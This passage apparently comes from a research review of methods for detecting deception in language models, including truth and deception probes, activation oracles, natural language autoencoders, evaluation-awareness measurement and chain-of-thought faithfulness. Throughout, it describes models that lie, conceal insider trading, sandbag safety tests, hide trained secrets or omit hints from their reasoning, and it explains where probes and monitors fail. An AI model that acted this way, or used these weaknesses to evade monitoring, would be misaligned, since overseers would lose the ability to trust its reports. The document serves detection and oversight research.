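They also have an objection that would apply even to a perfectly accurate probe. Someone could forecast share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. His forecasts would be excellent and would depend entirely on what his uncle says, but they wouldn't be his uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares according to his own predictions. Likewise, a probe could extract the truth from a model's activations even if the model never acts on it.

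Some critics argue that language models have no beliefs at all because they only predict the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann think this confuses the goal of training with the means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans track the truth in many areas because it helps them do that. Whether language models also track the truth is then a question for experiments.

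*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) lists four requirements that experiments should test when looking for beliefs in a model. The representation should be accurate, coherent (for example, across negations) and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. Most studies of lie detection measure accuracy and, increasingly, uniformity. Testing whether the model uses the representation requires interventions, which are much rarer.

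### Probes for the intention to deceive

Another line of work looks for a state that accompanies deceiving, rather than for truth in general. The best-known example is a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues on Llama-3.3-70B. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe its method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The researchers give a model the same factual sentence twice, once after instructing it to pretend to be an honest person and once after instructing it to pretend to be a deceptive one. They train a linear probe to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the sentence. They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe sees "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false.

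The training data contain no lies by the model, since the researchers supply every word of the reply. The probe could therefore be detecting only an instruction to deceive. The tests partly address this objection because they used replies that the model wrote itself in quite different situations, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety test. The AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of chat unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive replies.

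That 1% comes from ordinary chat, such as requests for recipes or help with an email, which differs from the deceptive replies in subject and tone as well as in honesty. A probe that responded to any talk of secrecy, money or pretence could also score recipes low and insider trading high. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the probe would flag an honest conversation about fraud, and a monitor in a bank would see many of those.

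Thresholds are also easy to get wrong. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the study, they found that the released code had set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the chat replies, whereas the probe judges a reply by its average score. Suppose, for example, that 90 replies of 200 tokens score 0.1 throughout, and 10 replies of 5 tokens score 0.8. The short replies supply only 50 of the 18,050 tokens, so a threshold just above 0.1 flags less than 1% of the tokens but 10% of the replies. When the threshold was set from the replies' average scores instead, the share of lies caught on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

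Cooney and colleagues tested whether the probe detects lies better than a reader of the text does. They used open models from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, which they prompted to lie about trivia that the models otherwise got right. The reader was another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which was given the whole transcript, including any chain of thought, but not the instruction to lie. It beat the probe on all but four models. Those four, Llama-3.3-70B and three older Gemma models, don't write out their reasoning before answering. On Llama, the reader's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies judged honest) was 0.53, and the probe's was 0.84.

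So on this test the probe was worth having mainly where there was no written reasoning to read. The test somewhat favored reading the chain of thought, because nobody had told the models to keep the lie out of it. If models learn to leave lies out of their written reasoning, or to manage without it, probes may become relatively more useful.

### Different kinds of deception

A detector that works on one kind of lie may fail on another. Natarajan and colleagues tested probes on ten collections of deceptive and honest replies from Gemma 2 9B. The probe using the original pair of instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689. Its AUROC was only 0.374 on a collection in which the model is pressured to contradict facts it has learned, meaning that it scored an honest reply as more deceptive than a lie more than half the time.

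They then wrote instructions for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as white lies, evasion, concealment and forgery, along with some more general instructions, and trained a probe on each. The single probe that did best on a small validation sample had a mean score of 0.721. Choosing the best specific probe for each collection gave 0.797. On the pressure collection, a probe trained on dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

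Some of that improvement comes from choosing the best probe after seeing the scores, since the highest of 16 scores will beat the average even if all the probes are equally good. The researchers therefore chose the best probe on half of each collection and tested it on the other half, where it came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% expected by chance. They also generated new examples of each kind of deception, and the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases. Matching a probe to a kind of deception therefore helps, but it requires knowing beforehand which kind to expect.

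Probes trained on part of a collection and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten collections, so low scores elsewhere don't mean that the activations lack the information. The gap probably arises partly because different deceptions lie along different directions, and partly because the near-perfect probes rely on quirks of their own collections.

More varied training data, the obvious remedy, has had mixed results. Cooney and colleagues tried this with data from Natarajan and colleagues. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B. The median over all the models fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

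Some deception involves no false statement. A seller who is asked whether a car has ever been in an accident and answers "I've driven it for ten years without a scratch" may be hiding an accident in the eleventh year. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Even a truth probe that works well has no falsehood to detect in such cases, though a probe for intention might still respond.

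*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) used probes and steering to compare a model's spontaneous deception with deception it was told to commit, and found that being able to detect deception does not always mean being able to control it. One would expect this if some probes read a by-product of deceiving.

### Lies that training has put there

The lies discussed so far all came from a prompt or a scenario. A more worrying case is a model that has acquired something to hide during training. To test detectors on this case, researchers deliberately train particular traits into models, but they must then show that the model believes the opposite of what it says. A model trained to say that the sky is green may believe it, or may produce the sentence as a reflex.

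Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of such models and found little evidence of belief in most of them. They therefore trained 13 of their own, each of which mentions its secret in its chain of thought and denies it in its reply. One secretly assumes that every user is a woman. It denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly, but uses feminine forms when asked to translate an English sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. On new indirect tasks like this one, the better of the model's two versions acted on its assumption 78% of the time, which a trained denial alone would not explain.

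Three detectors that do not read the chain of thought did much worse on these models than on prompted lies:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe after Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

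The first row shows two failures. The probe tended to rank lies above honest replies, but imperfectly (AUROC 0.75). Its threshold, set on ordinary chat, was also misplaced for these replies, so it classified them barely better than chance (balanced accuracy 0.52). An auditor with some known honest replies from the same model could recover only part of the loss by moving the threshold.

The two probes also fail for different reasons. The researchers gave an ordinary model the gender secret as an instruction, without any training. The first probe was still at chance, so it fails on this kind of lie whether the lie comes from training or from an instruction. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, so its failure after training seems to be due to the training itself. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) adds that developers can train a model to evade this kind of readout, and recommends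 combining it with other checks.

The language model that reads the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had kept only responses in which the chain of thought revealed the belief. The problem is general. To prove that a test case is a lie, someone must first establish what the model believes, which is already a kind of lie detection. Every test set therefore leaves out the lies that no method can find.

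How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several in an audit, which they call the weak hope. They consider the strong hope, that detectors will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with probability at least 95%", well out of reach. A detector that responds to misbehaviour in general would be enough for the weak hope, but the strong hope requires one that can read the model's beliefs when nobody can check them by other means.

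### Role-play, fiction and honest mistakes

Even with perfect readings of truth and of deception, there would be cases that neither could sort out. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney". It might do so for any of these reasons:

| Why the model writes it | Does its state mark the statement as false? | Does its state represent deception? | Is it lying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has the fact wrong | No | No | No |
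| It wants the user to believe something false | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is playing an ignorant tourist in a game the user asked for | Probably | Perhaps | No |
| It is quoting a swindler in a novel | Probably | Yes, the swindler's | No |

A truth probe would flag the last three rows, and a deception probe would flag the second, the fourth and perhaps the third. Combining the probes does not single out the lie, because the remaining difference is who is speaking to whom and whether the listener knows it.

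Natarajan and colleagues found that the original probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. They cite earlier work suggesting that such probes partly distinguish recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. In one of their examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allow it to leave out damaging information. An airline executive asks whether the company knew about a software fault before two crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may respond to the model departing from its assigned role, in which a lie would have been expected. A probe trained on outright lies correctly classified the same answer as not deceptive.

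Role-play also makes the test data unreliable. A model told to play a character may temporarily adopt the character's belief, in which case Cooney and colleagues would not count its false statement as a lie. The test would then wrongly penalize a probe for not flagging the statement. The objection that the model still knows the truth assumes that it has a single set of beliefs behind all its characters. The experiments with Alice give some reason to doubt that a probe could pick out such a set, even if it exists.

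Honest mistakes cause a similar problem. One widely used test asks questions about dangerous biology and chemistry, and counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers correctly when the question is framed harmlessly. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the answer key, and it flagged close to a third of the questions in the underlying set as faulty. Among the replies labelled as lies, its judgment differed from the answer key in 34% of cases. The checking model makes mistakes too, but manual spot checks found a similarly high error rate in the questions. Some of the replies labelled as lies may therefore be correct answers or honest mistakes.

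A better experiment on these cases could hold one false sentence fixed and vary only its setting, so that the model tells it to a user who relies on it, gives it to a character in a story, or reports that someone else said it. A probe for the model's own deceptive intent should respond only to the first setting. High accuracy when the comparison text is recipes and emails does not show this, because, as with control tasks, the comparison has to target the particular shortcut a probe might be using.

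## Translating activations into words

A probe gives a score only for the property it was trained to detect. If a deception probe scores high because the model is writing fiction, the researcher sees only the high score. To test whether fiction explains it, she has to think of that possibility herself, collect labelled examples of fiction and train another probe.

Several groups have trained language models, called *activation verbalizers*, to describe activations in words. A researcher can give a verbalizer an activation and ask a question such as "Is this text fiction?" or ask for a description. Anthropic hopes that such models can serve as probes "on demand", since the researcher only has to write down the property that interests her. But because a verbalizer is itself a capable language model, it can produce a fluent answer even when the activation doesn't support it.

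### Questions and answers about activations

To train a verbalizer, researchers need activations paired with true statements about them, which nobody can write by looking at the raw numbers. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) avoids this problem by controlling the input that produces the activations. Suppose researchers instruct the model whose activations they want to read, called the *target model*, to talk like a pirate, and record its activations during a conversation. Because they know the instruction, they also know the answer to questions such as "How will the assistant speak?". A second language model then learns to answer from only the activations and the question. As Barez and colleagues explain, an off-the-shelf language model writes both the instructions and the question-answer pairs, so the method needs no hand labelling.

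However, the answers describe the instruction, and the activations may not contain all of it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) argues that many of these answers are hard to retrieve from the activations. If so, training may reward guessing.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on a wider mixture of about a million examples. They kept the questions about instructions and added seven existing classification tasks, reworded as yes-or-no questions such as "Is this sentiment positive?". They also trained the verbalizers to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones the activations came from. This task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

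An activation enters the oracle much as a word does. The oracle's prompt gives the layer that the activations came from, then one placeholder (a question mark) for each activation, then the question. After the oracle's second layer, the program changes the placeholder's vector h to

h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖,

where v is the activation and ‖v‖ is its length. If h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 20), the program shrinks v to (0, 5) and the result is (3, 9). The rescaling keeps a very large activation from swamping the prompt. The later layers then process the sum as they would the vector for any other token.

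The oracle's most impressive results came from models trained to keep secrets. In one test, each model gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle, trained only on activations from the original model before it had a secret, named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads internal states. In another test, models followed hidden instructions in their prompts, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the earlier methods. On that second test, though, clever prompting with no access to the model's internals still revealed the secret more often than the oracle did.

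### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle answers only what someone asks. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced *natural language autoencoders*, which need neither questions nor labelled answers. The idea is that a good description of an activation should contain enough information to rebuild it. The method works as follows:

1. The target model processes a text, and the researchers record its activation h at one token and one layer. They scale h to length 1.
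2. The *verbalizer*, a copy of the target model, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with h (scaled up again) in place of one token's vector. It writes four or five short passages.
3. The *reconstructor*, another copy that ends at the layer h came from, reads only the description. A simple learned function turns its last activation into a guess, ĥ.
4. The loss is the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², averaged over many activations. Training adjusts both copies to reduce it.

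The researchers measure success by the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which compares the loss with that of a reconstructor that ignores the description and always guesses the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

Suppose there are only four activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their average is (0, 0), so using the average as every reconstruction gives a mean squared error of 1. If the reconstructor outputs (0.8, 0.6) for (1, 0), its squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4. If its error is also 0.4 on the other three, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.4/1 = 0.6. A perfect reconstructor would have an FVE of 1.

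Training can't start from plain copies of the target model, because the verbalizer has never processed an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of various pieces of text. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

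The rest of the training used reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. The FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models.

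The loss does not require the descriptions to be readable. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. To check for a hidden code in the final descriptions, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

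The main advantage of a description over an oracle is that it may mention something nobody thought to ask about. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian while it was still reading the prompt, even before the one obvious cue, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This led them to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and they later found such examples.

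### Confabulation

The descriptions also include made-up details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, shows a description that attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt containing nothing like it. A *confabulation* is a fluent description that the underlying state does not support.

To study these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model break descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations into claims and compare each one with the input text. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records got the subject right but referred to a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tended to damage the reconstruction more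 than deleting a false one, but this pattern was too noisy to verify individual claims.

These checks cover only claims about the input, which anyone can verify by reading it. Nobody has shown that the same rules of thumb work for claims about the model's thinking. A verbalizer that correctly identifies a text's theme might still be wrong about what the model intends to do with the text, and it could repeat the same error at ten tokens in a row.

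Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that confabulation increased and the writing got worse as the reconstructions improved. They also tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The input text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions. A separate model that read only these descriptions could still pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time, so the descriptions evidently carry a lot of information in a misleading form. The error rates may be somewhat too high, since a correct claim about what the model expected to come next would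 also count as unsupported if the text didn't imply it.

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss. Suppose a description reveals only that the activation is either (1, 0) or (−1, 0). That rules out half of the four possibilities, but the average of the remaining two is still (0, 0), so the reconstructor's best guess doesn't improve and the verbalizer gets no reward. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same description now helps because it rules out (0, 1). Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61% on Gemma-3-12B and from 84% to 72% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with their reruns of the original method, with little change in how much the descriptions revealed.

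A natural language autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even when its descriptions are implausible. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, replaced the summaries in the warm start with entirely implausible statements. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

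*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can have a high FVE even if part of it is false. A description might link an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough to identify the activation, so the second half could be false and lower the FVE little or not at all. A high FVE therefore isn't evidence that a description is true of the model's thinking. But the argument doesn't show that such descriptions are usually false, and finding out requires some other test.

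### Evaluation awareness as a test without an answer key

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should raise or lower this belief in Opus 4.6 and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly.

For each transcript, they generated descriptions at 50 random tokens in the model's responses. A grading model looked for signs in each description that Opus recognised a test, and a single positive description was enough to flag the transcript. When two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, they agreed with the grading model on 97%. They then tried three manipulations:

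1. *Tests and real use.* They compared transcripts from 16 evaluations with transcripts of real use.
2. *Steering.* They added or subtracted a steering vector for being tested. On all six evaluations in the main experiment, adding it raised the share of flagged transcripts and subtracting it lowered the share.
3. *Realism.* They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look like real requests. One chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just run the measurement in a lab. The flagged share fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

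In real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, or 4%. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the descriptions probably reflected the topic. The researchers treated 4% as an approximate noise floor. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic's summary gives 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark. The figure for ordinary conversations on claude.ai was below 1%.

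The 4% floor is uncertain, because 2 cases out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. A rate just above 5% on an evaluation is therefore not clearly different from the rate on real coding work, but the 26% on SWE-bench Verified is harder to explain by this uncertainty.

That 26% is not a calibrated probability. It doesn't mean that Opus thought there was a 26% chance of being in a test, or that it recognised exactly 26% of the problems as tests. The number depends heavily on the rule that one description in 50 is enough. Suppose each description had a 1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, independently of the others. The rule would then flag

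1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

of transcripts. With 10 descriptions per transcript instead of 50, it would flag about 10%.

The method can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, Opus wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions indicated. The randomly chosen tokens mostly fell outside the short passage where it wrote this, and even descriptions of tokens right next to the passage did not mention a test. For these reasons, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions with one another.

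Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they argue that none of the three manipulations shows that this state is a belief about being tested. A state that tracked how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it has the format of a benchmark, would respond in the same way. Their objection seems right for the comparison with real use and for the realism edits. Steering has a different weakness, which is that the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the verbalizer may have detected only what they had added.

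A better experiment would change the belief without changing how artificial the prompt looks. For example, the same stilted exam question could come with convincing evidence that a student had pasted it in, or evidence that it belonged to a test. If the descriptions track a belief, they should differ between the two versions.

### Whose knowledge is it?

An older objection applies to all of these methods. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that a verbalizer's output may reflect only the text that the target model read, or the verbalizer's own knowledge. The paper tests a LatentQA decoder and Patchscopes, an earlier method that inserts activations into a model that has had no special training.

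Earlier studies tested such verbalizers on questions like which currency a country uses, given activations from a text that names the country. Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, but no activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the copy averaged 64%, the same as the LatentQA decoder and well above Patchscopes at 38%. On Ministral 8B, the copy scored 68% and the decoder scored 61%. A verbalizer can therefore do well on these questions without conveying anything about the target model's internals.

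They then showed how a verbalizer might do this by training one model to rebuild the input text from the activations and having another answer the questions from the rebuilt text. This two-step system matched or beat the LatentQA decoder on four of the six kinds of question. In this shortcut, which researchers call *text inversion*, the verbalizer works out roughly what the text was and then answers as any reader could.

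The third experiment used facts that only the target model had learned. Li and colleagues trained it on biographies of invented people and gave the verbalizer activations from prompts about them. The results for the LatentQA decoder were:

| Facts the target model learned | Country right | Other five attributes right |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the person's name | 72% | 1–42% |
| The same attributes, shuffled among people | 3% | 0–8% |
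| Invented attributes | 0% | 0% |

The decoder did well mainly when the right answer matched a stereotype about the name. Li and colleagues also reversed the set-up, teaching invented facts to the decoder but not to the target model. The target's activations therefore held none of these facts for a faithful decoder to report. The decoder still gave the invented answers 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, and it can only have got them from its own training.

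Some of the verbalizer's failures may have occurred because the activations contained little information that any method could read. In a variant with fewer possible answers, where both models had learned the same kind of facts, a linear probe on the activations did no better overall than the decoder. The experiments also used models with only about 8 billion parameters.

### How far the replies go

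The most direct reply comes from experiments on secret-keeping models. An oracle trained on the original model cannot have learned the secret. Karvonen and colleagues used prompts and replies that didn't reveal it, yet the oracle sometimes found it. They also built their own version of the test with shuffled biographies. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained model to about 14% for the full oracle, and it reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The trained target models could answer over 80% of open-ended questions about these people, so the oracles missed most of what the models had learned.

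*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides similar evidence for autoencoders. It applied existing verbalizers, without retraining, to 12 models that were hiding the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions named the secret word at 14 to 27% of token positions. Hints in the surrounding text could account for some of this, because these models give clues to the word. Together, the results are still good evidence that verbalizers can convey information found in neither the input nor their own training, but an auditor can't use them to identify which statements do so.

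*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested publicly released oracles and found many of their answers too vague to prove wrong. When pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently made up details. Many of their apparent successes could be explained by text inversion, which means recovering the input text from the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tries to fix this in training. A language model splits a chain of thought in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but the activations from that part should plausibly contain the answer. This makes recovering the text alone less useful for answering the question.

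Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that their verbalizer has less opportunity to draw its own conclusions because it receives a single activation instead of the whole context. They prefer the verbalizer to asking the target model afterwards whether it was being tested, since a follow-up question lets the model combine clues it hadn't combined at the time and relies on the model to answer honestly.

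Restricting the input probably helps, but a single activation can still encode a lot of text. Li and colleagues rebuilt the input from one activation, and answers based on the rebuilt text matched Patchscopes on about half of the question types. Anthropic gives an example of how an oracle could make a mistake. A model may represent several clues that a user is Irish without inferring that he is. The oracle might combine the clues and wrongly report that the model believes he is Irish. One activation would be enough for this mistake if it contained all the clues.

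The strongest reply is to steer the target model with an edited description, as in the experiment that changed a rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse". The evidence then comes from the model's behaviour and doesn't depend on the reconstructor's score. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that steering towards "mouse" might promote that word whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. They address this with an experiment on rewards in which the edited word is not part of the answer.

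Šekrst and Geld think that even editing a state leaves it unclear what kind of state it is. The edit adds its own content to the model, which may respond as it would to a new sentence in the prompt. The experiment then shows that the state affects the choice, but not whether it is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards one output. Editing is also useful only when a claim predicts a change in behaviour that a researcher can look for.

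### Sensitivity to wording and layer

An oracle's answer also depends on how the researcher asks. In the car-wash experiment, the oracle did far better when asked a question that named both options than when asked an open one. A third wording, "What is the model recommending?", fell in between, identifying the recommendation in 7 of 16 responses from the same activations. Jo concludes that a negative answer means little unless the same wording has already worked on a case with a known answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple changes to the questions they asked their own oracles shifted scores by about 10% in either direction.

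Naming the options makes a question easier to answer, but it also lets the oracle guess from them, and their order can affect its answer. To correct for order, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks whether the target model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", asks again with the two words swapped, and averages the results. Suppose the oracle favours "evaluation" by 3 points when that word comes last and "deployment" by 1 point when the order is reversed. Averaging cancels the oracle's bias toward the last option and leaves a weak preference for "evaluation" of (3 − 1)/2 = 1 point.

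Asking an oracle the same question repeatedly can show how much to trust its answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested four oracles whose accuracy ranged from 17% to 65%. For free-text answers, the best predictor of whether an oracle was right was how often 20 sampled answers agreed. However, an oracle with a consistent bias would give the same wrong answer 20 times, so agreement does not prove that an answer is right.

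The choice of layer also matters, because each natural language autoencoder reads only one, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model with a planted objective, descriptions from a layer just before the midpoint mentioned the objective. Descriptions from the later layer mentioned some of the habits the objective produced, but not the objective. A researcher who had used only the later layer might have taken the habits for unrelated quirks.

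A verbalizer may also fail to mention something present in the activation it reads. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether an oracle can put it into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle reports no sign of a property, a researcher with labelled examples of it can train a probe on the same activations. A probe that detects the property would show that the information was present.

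## Reported reasoning and actual reasoning

Most people who want to know why a model did something read the reasoning it wrote instead of using a verbalizer. This takes little effort and requires no access to activations. Whether the written reasoning is good enough depends on what they want from it.

A *faithful report* names the factors that in fact produced the answer. A plausible report only has to convince its reader, a complete one leaves out no factor that mattered, and a useful one lets the reader catch what she is looking for. Suppose an agent deletes a log file, mainly because the log records a mistake the agent made and partly because the disk is nearly full. It could account for this in several ways:

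| What the agent writes | Plausible | Faithful | Complete | Useful for catching a cover-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm removing old files." | Yes | No | No | No |
| "The log shows my mistake, so I'm deleting it." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The log shows my mistake, and the disk is nearly full." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "My supervisor told me to destroy the evidence." | Hardly | No | No | Yes |

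The supervisor story is false, but a monitor looking for cover-ups would still stop the agent. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open…* therefore separates faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is whether a reader can tell from the text that a model is taking bad actions. Monitorability depends on the reader as well as the text, since a weak monitor can miss an explicit admission.

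In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released code for one measure of monitorability, g-mean², which multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no good cases. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that most frontier reasoning models are fairly monitorable. Monitors that saw only actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read the chain of thought.

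### When the text does the work

Some reasoning text is part of a model's computation, and some only accompanies computation that happens in the activations. The design of a transformer gives one reason to expect the text to be part of the computation on hard problems. Attention in layer 10 can read only the representations of earlier tokens that enter layer 10, not those produced by later layers. Information therefore moves up through the layers as it passes from token to token. In a network with 80 layers, a chain of computations that each depend on the previous one can run through at most 80 layers. The model can continue the chain from the first layer only by writing a token and reading it as input.

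*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that sufficiently long serial reasoning must use the chain of thought as working memory, much as most people need paper to multiply two seven-digit numbers. The limit applies to the number of sequential steps, not the total amount of work, because a network can do a great deal in parallel within its 80 layers.

Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, the text may not be faithful. It could leave out the factor that steered the reasoning, or the model could learn to encode its reasoning in innocent-looking words. On easy questions, the experiments on settled choices suggest that models often settle on an answer before most of the written reasoning appears. The text might still correctly describe how the model reached the answer, but the model did not need a correct description to reach it.

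### The hint test

The standard test of faithfulness supplies a cause that the experimenter controls:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different option, such as a remark that the user favours B.
3. If the answer moves to B, check whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples at the start of the prompt so that the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on the real question. Across 13 tasks, cues like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations for biased answers that they read, only one mentioned the bias, and the others gave ordinary-looking arguments for the wrong option.

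Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that did, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The rates were lower on difficult science questions than on general exam questions. Responses that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

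Some answers would have changed without any cue, since models usually pick their words partly at random. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions twice, first without a cue and then with a cue pointing to an option it did not choose the first time. The second time, 30 answers move to the cued option and 10 move to one of the other two. If chance moves about five answers to each of those two, it probably moves about five to the cued option as well, so the cue accounts for roughly 25 of the 30. If 10 of the 30 come with an admission that the cue played a role, the admission rate is 10/25 = 40% instead of 10/30 = 33%.

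Guan and colleagues added a filter to their tests, called cross-fit filtering, to deal with questions where such noise dominates. Cross-fitting generally means choosing the questions with one batch of samples and scoring them with another, so that a fluke in the first batch does not also inflate the score.

If a model's stated reasoning rarely mentions the hints that influenced its answers, this shows that the text is unfaithful, but it does not show that the model is hiding anything. Similarly, a shopper who picks a brand because it was at eye level may sincerely say that she likes the taste. A high rate of mention is also limited evidence, because the text could mention every planted hint and still omit some other influence that was not tested.

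The type of hint also matters a great deal. A cue such as "the answer is B" can affect the answer directly, but "the right option's number is the remainder when 7 × 23 is divided by 4" is useless until the model works out that 161 leaves a remainder of 1. Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that models tend to write out their reasoning when a hint requires computation. Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise?* reports the same pattern in eleven models, which readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but wrote out the computation for harder hints in their reasoning.

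This is reassuring about complicated misbehaviour, which would presumably need complicated reasoning. But what counts as complicated depends on the model. If one model has to work through a hint in writing, its successor may be able to use the same hint without writing out its reasoning.

### What internal evidence adds

In a hint test, the experimenter knows the cause of the model's behavior because she planted it. When a model does something unexpected in an audit, she has to find the cause, and evidence from the model's internal states can help her compare it with the model's written reasoning.

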